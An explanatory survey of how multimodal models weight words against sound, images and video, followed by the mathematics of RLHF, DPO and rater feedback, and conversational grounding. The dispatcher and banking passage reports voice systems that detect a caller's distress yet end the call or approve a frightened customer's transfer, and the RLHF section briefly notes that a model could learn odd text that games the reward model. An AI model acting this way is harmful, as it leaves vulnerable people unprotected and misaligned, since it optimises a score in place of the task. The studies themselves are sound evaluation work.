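Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, synthesised 2,000 clips in which speakers make false claims about how they sound, such as an elderly speaker claiming to be a child or several people saying that only one person is speaking. Across 12 models, answers to questions about the sound matched the voice 15% of the time and the words 64% of the time. Most questions had four options, so random guessing would have matched the voice more often than the models did.

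The researchers then played the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves properties such as pitch and volume. GPT-4o Audio's accuracy rose from 8.6% to 43.9%, and the other six models in this test also improved. The words had kept the models from making full use of the voice.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the clips are odd because people seldom lie about their own pitch. A model that believes what speakers tell it about themselves will usually be right. Sarcasm is a more natural conflict between words and tone of voice. In one item from *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), a speaker calls a party fantastic in an angry voice, and the model answers "excitement". Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues built on that paper's benchmark in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) and found that audio models followed the text in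 78% of conflicts over emotion, speaker identity and sarcasm.

Removing the conflict doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), models performed at chance when detecting pain in voices reading neutral sentences, but did very well when the speakers put the pain into words. OpenAI's gpt-realtime reported pain in 85% of the neutral clips from speakers who weren't in pain.

### Why the words win

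A sensible listener would trust whichever source is more reliable. Suppose an image and a sentence both give estimates of the same quantity, with errors that follow bell curves of variance $\sigma_I^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$. The best combined estimate gives the image a weight of

$$w_I = \frac{1/\sigma_I^2}{1/\sigma_I^2 + 1/\sigma_T^2}$$

If the image's errors are typically half as large as the sentence's, the image should get a weight of 0.8. People combine their senses in roughly this way.

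In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested six vision-language models against a similar standard. Each model had to estimate a marker's position on a ruler from a blurred picture and a sentence that placed the marker within some interval. On some trials, the picture and the sentence disagreed slightly. All six models gave the picture more weight when it was relatively more reliable, but their adjustments were 11% to 82% as large as an ideal observer's. Between 39% and 78% of the answers copied the interval's midpoint.

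Models can still rely mainly on a picture when it is clear. Xie and Alanwar also recoloured objects in photographs, and the models reported the false colour, such as purple for a banana, in 64–79% of undegraded pictures. Naming the banana in the question, instead of calling it an "object", lowered this rate by 4 to 9 points. So these models do not always favour text over other inputs.

Xie and Alanwar suggest that training teaches a model to rely on whatever best predicts the right answer. In much speech training the words predict it very well, and a model then gains little by learning to use the voice. They didn't run their own experiments on audio models, but the suggestion fits what those models contain. In Gemma 4 12B, Peng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors to tell which of two stretches of speech was higher in pitch. The classifier was right 97.9% of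 the time and the model's own answers 49.4% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. (Some information does get lost on the way in. Pang and colleagues found that cues about the voice can fade in the deeper layers of audio encoders.)

A little extra training can also repair the neglect. Peng and colleagues trained small add-on modules for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 219 hours of audio with questions about how it sounded. Accuracy on stress and intonation rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, slightly above Gemini's, while accuracy on questions about the words hardly changed. $S$ rose from 1.8 to 38.9 points, so most of the improvement came from the recordings. The training questions had the same formats as many of the test questions, which makes the comparison with Gemini a little unfair, but the model could not have learned the answers from the formats alone.

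### Detecting distress without acting on it

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial voice systems in the role of an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call. The caller cried while insisting nothing was wrong, and every system ended the call in all five runs. When a bank customer authorised a transfer in a frightened voice, the systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs. Yet when the researchers asked, three of the four systems could reliably tell that the speaker sounded distressed or frightened.

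That study used only a few scenarios and synthetic voices. Mangla ran a much larger test with 183 scenarios. In each, the caller's words stay the same, but a change in the sound changes what the agent should do. In one, a customer agrees to have a utility disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The four leading systems all identified the monitor when asked about it, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold that the rules require for vulnerable customers.

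When the sound meant that the systems should protect the caller, the 28 systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time, compared with 58% for a pipeline that worked only from transcripts. Taking in audio directly helped, but less than one might hope. Mangla could also run 23 of the systems on the transcripts alone, and for 11 of these, the sound changed the system's actions significantly more than it changed the pipeline's.

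In emotional calls, the four leading systems clearly outperformed the words-only comparison when their instructions stated the relevant rule, but showed no detectable advantage when they had to work out the rule themselves. Mangla estimates that perfect detection of the sounds would raise these systems' scores by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that perfect decisions about what they had detected would raise them by 0.28. This exploratory analysis suggests that the leading systems' main problem is social grounding rather than perception, because they lack, or don't apply, the knowledge of what people expect from somebody who can tell that a caller is crying.

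### Sounds without words

When there are no words to rely on, a model has to use the sound itself. *SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 systems on 2,400 two-option questions about basic properties of sounds, such as which of two clips is louder or whether a sound comes from near or far. People got 91% right. The best system, Qwen3-Omni, got 72%, and about half of the systems scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

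Scores varied widely between properties. Qwen3-Omni scored 99% on texture and 87% on pitch, but 51% on both direction and distance, and no system got above 60% on either. For people, comparing two sounds was usually at least as easy as judging one, but the models showed no such pattern. For example, Qwen3-Omni scored 99% when counting the sounds in a single clip but only 65% when comparing the counts in two.

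Here too, classifiers trained on the encoders' output mostly beat the complete models, although the Qwen models were exceptions. The systems date from January 2026 or earlier, so current models may score much higher. The three human listeners answered only a tenth of the questions, but the differences between sounds were deliberately easy for people to notice.

### Do pictures help a model learn spoken words?

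A speech encoder's vectors mostly reflect how words sound, so training on pictures might help it more than it helps a text encoder. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots, 2025) compares encoders with and without visual training, using one matched pair for text and one for speech. The text pair is BERT and a version of BERT trained further on captioned pictures. The speech pair is wav2vec2 and FaST-VGS+, which starts from wav2vec2 and learns from pictures with spoken captions.

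They took 117 words in nine groups, such as vegetables, vehicles and emotions, and measured how well each group held together. If a word's average distance to its own group is $a$ and its average distance to the nearest other group is $b$, its silhouette score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means a tight, separate group, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. The table gives averages for the best layer of each model.

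| Encoder | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, before and after pictures | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.34 → 0.42 |
| wav2vec2, before and after pictures | 0.50 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.14 |

Training with pictures made word meanings clearer in the text encoder and less clear in the speech encoder, but it also made the speech encoder represent different recordings of the same word more alike. It makes sense for a model to learn this first, since "dog" sounds different from every speaker and the model has to recognise the word before it can learn much about dogs from a picture. Sauter and colleagues conclude that current visual training methods improve how a model represents meaning only where its vectors already reflect meaning strongly.

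One pair of models of each kind is weak evidence for a general rule. The researchers also used the group labels to choose the dimensions that best separated the groups, so the scores measure what can be extracted from the vectors. The groups may be much less obvious in the full set of dimensions. Most audio language models avoid the problem anyway, because they attach sound to a language model that has already learned word meanings from text.

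### What only moving pictures show

Video shows the order of events, which a single photograph doesn't. For example, a video of a half-full glass shows whether somebody is filling it or drinking from it. Video can also show that a ball that rolls behind a sofa comes out at the other end, and that a vase broke after a ball hit it.

Motion gives information about depth as well. If a camera with focal length $f$ moves sideways by a distance $B$, an object at depth $Z$ shifts across the picture by

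$$\Delta x = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

When a video camera moves sideways, a cup one metre away shifts ten times as far across the image as a tree ten metres away. A single photograph gives only indirect clues to distance, such as the usual sizes of cups and trees.

Language models that receive video as sampled stills lose much of it. At $r$ frames per second, the chance that an event lasting $d$ seconds appears in any frame is $\min(1, rd)$. At one frame per second, an event of 0.2 seconds appears one time in five. At five frames per second it always appears, but perhaps only once, and one frame can't show which way something was moving. Capturing the event twice every time requires ten frames per second. At that rate, even at its lowest level of detail, Gemma 4 would reach its limit after about six minutes of video instead of an hour.

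### Possible and impossible events

Models built for short clips can process more frames. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from video without any language. Training hides parts of each clip, and an encoder turns the visible parts into vectors. A second network, the predictor, then estimates the vectors for the hidden parts. Because it predicts vectors rather than pixels, it can leave out unpredictable details like the flicker of leaves.

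To test what such a model has learned about physics, researchers borrow a method from the study of infants, who look longer at impossible events. They show the model two similar clips, one of which breaks a physical law, for example because an object vanishes behind a screen. The model passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible clip.

Early results were strong on IntPhys, a test of this type. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reported that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, matched or beat people on it. According to *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), one version of the original V-JEPA scored 92% on IntPhys but 67% on GRASP and 59% on InfLevel, two other tests of this type.

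*IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder successor to IntPhys with more complex and varied scenes, gave much less reason for optimism. Most models scored about 50%, which is chance. People scored 96.4%, according to *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025). A small V-JEPA model trained for that paper on SAYCam, a few hundred hours of video from cameras worn by young children, scored 50%. A version of V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 10,000 times as much video scored 52%, so more footage of the same general sort doesn't look like a promising remedy.

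As with pitch, though, the vectors contain more information than the standard test detects. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the vectors of several video models and applied them to scenes from IntPhys 2. Each scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and a classifier had to rank both possible clips above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. The best result was 73.9%, with VideoMAE. A trained classifier may learn quirks of the benchmark as well as physics, so this is an upper estimate of what the models had learned by themselves.

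### Out of sight

A single score per clip can't show what a model retains about a hidden object. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) rendered scenes in which a ball moves along a row, hid the ball's path from V-JEPA 2, and had the predictor fill in the hidden region. They compared the predictor's output with the encoder's vectors for two versions of the scene, one where the ball continued and one where it had vanished.

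In 92% of scenes, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball at the moment the ball disappeared from view. About a quarter of a second later, it was closer in none. Predictions were better when the ball had stopped moving before it was hidden, averaging 41%, but copying the last view of the ball would have scored over 97%.

These figures are for one size of the model, with most of the frame visible. When the researchers also hid 90% of the rest of the frame, as in V-JEPA 2's training, this version's predictions kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, but those of the smaller and larger versions still lost it almost at once. Even when the prediction was closer to the empty scene, it contained a faint trace of the ball.

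The encoder can represent the ball well, so the fault lies with the predictor. A plausible cause is V-JEPA 2's training, which hides the same block in every frame of a clip. The predictor can therefore often fill in the block from what surrounds it at that instant, and seldom needs to use information from earlier frames.

The model's predictions depended on how it was trained. Training only the predictor for 3,000 steps on balls in closed boxes raised the share of scenes in which it kept the boxed ball from 5% to 100%. The same training raised its IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%, but so did training without any boxes. The original IntPhys, on which V-JEPA had matched people, is therefore a poor test of whether a model keeps track of hidden objects.

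### Drawing a future and predicting one

Video generators face a stricter requirement, since they have to produce every pixel of what happens next. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on pairs of nearly identical starting pictures with opposite outcomes. In one picture, a box might overhang the edge of a table by slightly too little to fall, and in the other by just enough to fall. To solve a pair, a model had to generate the right outcome for both pictures.

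The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of the pairs on average. It solved 31.3% with realistic scenes, but no model exceeded 5.3% with simulated ones. Guessing independently on each half of a pair would solve 25%. Scores can fall below this partly because a model that shows the box falling every time solves no pairs, and because Luo and colleagues counted unclear videos as wrong.

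A second test controls for this. It places the box at four equally spaced positions, and only the step between the second and third crosses the tipping point. The generators changed their outcomes about as often on the other two steps as on that one. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in words from the same pictures, changed its answer on 61% of the steps that crossed the tipping point and 15% of the others. An agent that wrote code to measure the picture located the tipping point quite precisely.

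So the pictures contained the necessary information, and the generators weren't using it. They had less trouble drawing the outcome, since the best model solved 73.7% of the pairs when the prompt stated what would happen. These generators have learned much more about what a falling box looks like than about when a box falls. Their training does little to teach them when it falls, because either ending looks like an ordinary video, and real footage rarely includes two scenes that differ by a few millimetres.

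### Watching and acting

Somebody who can move the box doesn't have to wait for such footage. Statisticians express the difference between watching and acting with the *do* operator, which marks something that an agent brings about regardless of the circumstances. In kitchen videos, people wearing oven gloves are usually about to handle something hot, although putting on gloves doesn't heat anything:

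$$P(\text{hot}\mid\text{gloves}) > P(\text{hot}\mid do(\text{gloves})) = P(\text{hot})$$

A model trained only on video can learn which events tend to occur together. If the videos are varied enough, it may also be able to work out what effects actions have, since the people in them are acting on the world, but it can't choose an experiment to check.

A robot-control model may follow the scene instead of its instruction if the two always match in its training data. Xie and Alanwar's review tested OpenVLA-OFT, which takes in images and a written instruction and outputs movements, on simulated tasks. In one set, the same scene had ten possible goals, so only the instruction identified the task. When the researchers swapped in a different instruction, the model carried it out 97% of the time. In another set, every task had its own arrangement of objects. There the model followed a swapped instruction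 at most 1% of the time and instead did the task that usually went with the arrangement. Its training had included no examples in which the arrangement and the instruction conflicted, so it had no evidence that it should follow the instruction.

Redundancy can't be the full explanation, because a second model, π0.5, followed the swapped instruction in 28% of the same cases. Xie and Alanwar also tried to create the problem artificially by adding a coloured square that identified the task to every training picture. The model never learned to use the square and went on following instructions, apparently because it could already read them. But imitating recorded movements is still partly a form of watching. A robot that could try an instruction in the "wrong" room, and be corrected, would soon learn what the instruction was for.

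Watching does seem to make learning to act much cheaper. According to the review, V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of video and then from fewer than 62 hours of robot video, which taught it how a scene changes when the arm makes a given movement. It could then pick up and place objects in two laboratories without further training there, succeeding 65–80% of the time depending on the object. Another system, mimic-video, replaced the usual vision-language model inside a robot controller with a video generator and needed only about a tenth as much robot data. (Whether the words in such systems refer to the objects they handle is a question for a later section.)

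## What does RLHF take from people?

The human input to RLHF is mostly a long series of choices between answers that the model itself wrote. How much social grounding RLHF can supply depends on how much information those choices contain and on the conditions in which people make them.

### Turning choices into scores

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for later models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built it from GPT-3 in three steps:

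1. Hired raters wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring ones more likely.

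In the second step, software splits each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a number $r$, its reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, converts the rewards of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

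Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become more probable. If the rater preferred answer $w$ to answer $l$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

Suppose the first answer's reward is 1.2 and the second's is 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first answer. If the rater prefers the first, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If the rater prefers the second, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient on the rewards is 2.7 times as large and points the opposite way.

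A reward only places an answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. Rewards of 11.2 and 10.2, for example, give the same prediction as any other two rewards that differ by 1. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last updated in November 2026, points out that the preferred answer is often incorrect. It may just be the less wrong of the two, but training still moves the model towards it.

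Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well reward models predict raters' choices. The models predicted 72.4% of choices correctly for raters whose data they were trained on, about as often as two raters agreed with each other (72.6%). For other raters, the figure was 69.6%. The drop is small, so most of what the models learned was shared across this group of raters.

### Turning scores into a new model

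The third step maximises the reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before this step. The second term averages $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new model's answers, so an answer that has become ten times as likely incurs a penalty of $2.3\beta$. The reward model is only reliable on answers like the ones that raters judged. Without the penalty, the language model could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well, or give the same high-scoring answer every time.

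The best possible model under this objective has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the earlier answers, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, were the only two possible and started out equally likely, the best model with $\beta = 1$ would give the first answer 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would give the first answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as often as the second. InstructGPT used an even lower $\beta$ of 0.02. Training stops well short of this optimum but moves the model toward it, so a preference that about a quarter of raters don't share can become something the model does almost every time.

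Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula can be turned around to express the reward in terms of the model. The reward equals $\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss gives direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

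DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no need to generate new answers during training. The loss starts at $\ln 2$, or 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving the probability of the other lowers the loss to 0.63. DPO is much simpler to run, but it uses the same comparisons from people.

### How many bits are in a choice?

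A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. Mistakes reduce this. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that each rater picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives $p = 0.84$. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, the information in a choice is

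$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.37 \text{ bits}$$

This estimate is rough because some disagreements reflect taste, not mistakes. Even people who have thought hard about the task disagree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25%.

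Rankings carry more information, but less than one bit per comparison. If A beats B and B beats C, comparing A with C adds nothing. Ignoring ties, a ranking of nine answers carries at most $\log_2 9!$, or 18.5 bits, although it gives 36 comparisons. At that rate, InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings would fit in 77 kilobytes, about the size of a 13,000-word plain text file.

The average also hides large differences between comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, treats a rater as somebody with limited attention and models the log odds of a choice as

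$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \eta + a\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that the rater would find after careful thought, $a$ is how much attention the rater pays to it, and $\eta$ is a habit such as favouring a familiar format. Suppose $\Delta = 3$ and $\eta = 0$. With full attention ($a=1$), the rater picks the better answer 95% of the time, and the choice carries about 0.72 bits. If the difference is hard to spot and $a = 0.1$, the rater picks the better answer only 57% of the time, and the choice carries 0.016 bits.

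A reward model can't distinguish two equally good answers from two answers whose difference nobody noticed, such as a fluent answer with a buried error and a clumsy but correct one. It would treat both pairs as near ties. Xing proves that collecting more choices doesn't solve this, because choices alone can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of attention.

Uneven attention can mislead a reward model even when most raters choose the better answer in every pair. Suppose A is the best answer, B the second best and C the worst. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time, perhaps because they notice C's flaw more easily next to B than next to A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted rewards put B above A, because B's large margin over C more than offsets its loss to A.

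No set of rewards can fit such choices exactly, so Xing looked for the resulting misfit in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models. The misfit was larger than chance would explain, but it was only 0.0034 bits per vote, and Xing notes that pooling different prompts and voters could also have caused it. So reducing preferences to a single number seems to lose little in these data. Differences that voters never noticed are a more serious worry, and we can't tell from votes how common those are.

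### Why so few bits can change so much

These limits on what the labels can convey about people's judgments don't restrict how much a model's behaviour changes. In 73% of comparisons on prompts kept out of training, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the version trained only on example answers. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) illustrates the general point with a choice among eight finished training runs. Picking one model conveys at most three bits, yet the best may score far higher than the others. The chosen model already had its abilities before the choice, and the three bits don't contain them. Similarly, one bit can determine whether a model answers in English or French, which changes every word of the answer, but one bit is too little information to learn French from.

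InstructGPT got better at following instructions in French and answering questions about code, though English made up over 96% of its raters' data and code made up very little of the rest. Its knowledge of French came from pre-training. The model had already learned ways of using words from text, and the raters' choices mostly taught it which of them suit an assistant.

People also contributed more than choices. Customers supplied most of the prompts used in the second and third steps, which gave the model practice with real requests. Raters wrote example answers, each of which contains far more information than a choice does. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions that defined a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that one of these instructions, to reward humility about what is known, taught the model to hedge when a plain answer would have been better.

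### The people doing the rating

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. They picked people who were good at spotting sensitive content and whose rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, and six found the work repetitive. An employer's survey of 19 people is thin evidence about working conditions, even for this one project. (Whose views such a group represents is a question for a later section.)

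Rating has since become an industry, and Lambert describes how AI companies buy comparisons from specialised vendors, which deliver them in weekly batches. A small contract might run for six weeks and cost about half a million dollars. Lambert lists basic open questions, such as whether repetitive rating changes people's preferences and whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

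InstructGPT's raters saw a prompt, usually written by a stranger, and the model's answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as giving harmful advice, and then ranked the answers. They had to work out what the stranger wanted without being able to ask, and they didn't know where the answer would be used. They could put questions to the researchers in a shared chat room. They could therefore build common ground with the researchers, but not with the model or the person who wrote the prompt.

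Some interfaces let raters do more. In an early one from Anthropic, the rater chatted with the model, chose between two replies, and could add notes. The rater also marked the strength of the preference on an eight-point scale, but the reward model's training used only which reply the rater preferred. If a rater writes "no, I meant the river bank", the model can use that in its next reply, and the rater can reward it for doing so. But the training target is the rater's choice, not the explanation.

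Researchers have tried to capture more of what raters know. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), raters marked different types of error in long answers, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each type. Lambert lists this and written feedback among the richer methods that developers have explored less, because the data are more complicated to collect.

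A rater would share little with a text-only model except the text, even with unlimited time and space for comments. If an answer claims that coconuts sink, the rater can mark it down but can't show the model a coconut floating in water. A vision-language model and its rater at least receive the same image.

### How a child gets corrected

Unlike a model trained with RLHF, a child learns many words through joint attention, in which the child and an adult attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so. For example, a child points at a coconut and says "ball". The adult looks where the child is pointing, says "No, that's a coconut", and perhaps hands it over. Within a few seconds the child has learned that the word was wrong, what the right word is and which object it applies to. The child also started the exchange, and can immediately try the new word on another round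 object.

A rater's choice shows at most that one text was worse than another. It doesn't identify the faulty word or supply a better one, and the preferred text may contain the same mistake.

Children learn words through more than correction. Adults leave many mistakes uncorrected, and children pick up many words by overhearing them. But Bender and Koller cite evidence that infants learned Mandarin sounds from a live speaker and not from television, which suggests that taking part in an exchange can matter as well as hearing the language.

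Models also reach RLHF after they have become fluent, so a closer comparison might be Lyre's Papageno, who knows the world only through text, radio and a telephone. In this version, he reads two sentences over the phone, and the person at the other end can only press 1 or 2 to show which was better. After a while, a machine trained to predict the person's choices takes over. Papageno's own sentences now have consequences, which his books couldn't provide. By the fourth test (whether a model can act or ask, and be corrected), this is progress over pre-training. But he can't find out why a sentence failed, and whether he learns to ask depends on whether the person rewards questions, which the next section examines.

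### How much of the feedback is still human?

The formulas don't require the choices to come from people. According to Lambert, one human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, and one from a leading model costs less than a cent.

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a model picks which of two answers better fits one of them. The rest of training is unchanged. A newer method gives a model a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one prompt. For a request to suggest museum exhibits, the rubric might require exactly five artefacts from different cultures. The model judges the answer against the criteria, and software combines its judgments into a single reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, though one that relies heavily on the judging model.

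Sometimes a program can check the model's answer. *Lecture 5* of the course for Lambert's *RLHF Book* gives the example of adding up the primes below 20, where a program can give a reward of 1 for the answer 77. If the prompt instead asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, someone or something has to judge the response. Developers call training with program-checked answers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and in practice they combine it with training on judged responses.

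Rewards for answers that can be checked are now central to post-training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from InstructGPT's three steps to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that learned to reason mainly through verifiable rewards. By 2026, several developers were training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then training one general model to match them all. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each have more than ten such specialists. Human comparisons don't appear in the survey's outlines of the 2026 recipes, but these are only slide-length summaries, and human preferences could easily enter through the training of the specialists.

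The label "RLHF" is a poor guide to what a training method takes from people. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, includes an RLHF stage in which an existing open reward model scores all the answers. The recipe uses no newly collected human labels. It trains on the prompts from an older collection of human comparisons but not on the preferences recorded there.

People are still involved, however. Lambert reports that companies widely regard human data as a major technical advantage, and that NVIDIA has combined human preferences from Scale AI with judgments by models. But the ratio of human to AI comparisons used to train the latest models is unknown outside the companies that make them.

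The proportion of feedback that comes from people matters for social grounding. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while labels from models are consistent but more biased. Consistency can make model labels better for training, but a judging model has no new contact with the people whose standards it applies. Everything it can pass on about how people use and judge words came from text, earlier raters or the principles in its instructions. A model that learns from such labels gets people's corrections at second hand, much as it got their use of words in pre-training. Checked answers depend even less on people, although they have the advantage that their correctness doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

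### Being corrected and being used

Lyre gives two reasons for crediting language models with weak social grounding. One is RLHF, which he links to social grounding in a single sentence near the end of his paper, without an argument. His main reason is how people use the models. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he argues that models take part in a community's language to the extent that people include them, and that they become more socially grounded the more useful they are and the more people accept them as partners in communication.

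Either reason can apply without the other. If a company trained a model with RLHF and nobody ever talked to it afterwards, people would have corrected it, but its words would play no part in anybody's life. The original GPT-3 was nearly the opposite case, since customers used it although it had learned only to predict text. By Lyre's main argument, GPT-3 had more social grounding than the unused model would have.

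RLHF still helps indirectly, because people adopt models they find useful. Raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and Lambert credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's success possible.

But use alone is a doubtful basis for social grounding. A satnav's "turn left" has a settled role in how people drive, yet hardly anybody would say that the device has joined their linguistic community. Lyre could answer that drivers don't treat a satnav as a partner in conversation. That seems right, but then we need to know what a partner must be able to do. If following a rule is a social practice, as Wittgenstein held, participants must be able to make mistakes by shared standards and adjust when others object.

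A model in use can take some correction. If you tell it that your family calls the sofa "the boat", it will usually go along with you for the rest of the conversation. Its parameters don't change as you talk, though, so the correction is lost when the conversation ends unless the software saves a note. RLHF does make lasting changes, but they mostly come from paid raters judging answers to other people's questions. The people who talk to a child also correct it, and what it learns from them lasts. Lyre compares the strongest models' social grounding to that of young children without citing evidence, and the comparison looks weakest on how each learns from correction.

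Feedback buttons in chat apps can combine use with lasting correction. Some apps ask users to choose between two answers or give one a thumbs up, and companies may train later models on the results or only use them to compare models. Users who press the button are responding to a model they actually use, about a question they wanted answered. Of everything called RLHF, this comes closest to the participation Lyre has in mind. But each press gives only about one bit of information, and users may press the button because an answer was right or because they enjoyed reading it.

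## Does RLHF help a model reach shared understanding in conversation?

Raters can teach a model to ask questions only by preferring answers that contain them. Researchers found that in one large preference dataset, the preferred answers contained fewer questions than the rejected ones. Training on such data somewhat encourages a model to guess what its user means, whereas people who are unsure what someone means usually have easy ways to find out.

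### How partners build common ground

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) compare conversation to a piano duet. The players have to coordinate content by choosing the same piece, and process by starting together and keeping the same tempo. Speakers also have to coordinate both, and they can't begin without some common ground, which consists of mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Clark and Brennan call the work of adding to this common ground *grounding*, which is the communicative sense of the term.

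What someone says becomes common ground when speaker and listener both believe that the listener has understood it well enough for their purposes. Suppose one flatmate asks another to pick up the parcel. This only *presents* the request. The second flatmate might accept it by saying "sure" or reaching for the keys, or might first ask "The one at the post office?" and hear "No, next door". How well the listener needs to understand depends on the situation. A surgeon asking for an instrument needs much more certainty of being understood than two strangers chatting in a queue.

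Partners also try to keep their *combined* effort low. A rough description followed by a quick question often takes less work than a description so careful that nobody could misunderstand it, so a clarifying question doesn't necessarily mean that the speaker did badly.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied this with a matching task. One person described figures so that a partner could identify them, and the pair repeated the task over several rounds. The describer first needed a whole sentence for one figure, about a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but eventually called it just "the ice skater". Psychologists call such a temporary agreement a *conceptual pact*. A model can learn from text what English speakers generally mean by "ice skater", but it can't learn in advance which figure these two people will use the words for.

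### Comparing a model's turns with people's

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three kinds of *grounding act*, or conversational moves that build or check common ground. A clarification question checks what the partner meant, such as a teacher asking "Oh, like a head girl?" after a student describes being leader of the class. A follow-up question asks for more about a message already taken as understood. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", counted only if it was the whole message.

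They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person acted as an emotional supporter, an English teacher or a fundraiser for charity. At each of this person's turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point, told it to play the role, and compared its message with what the person had written. GPT-4 sorted the messages into types, and its labels mostly agreed with the researchers' own. The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each act, first for people and then for GPT-3.5.

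| Conversation | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarification question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
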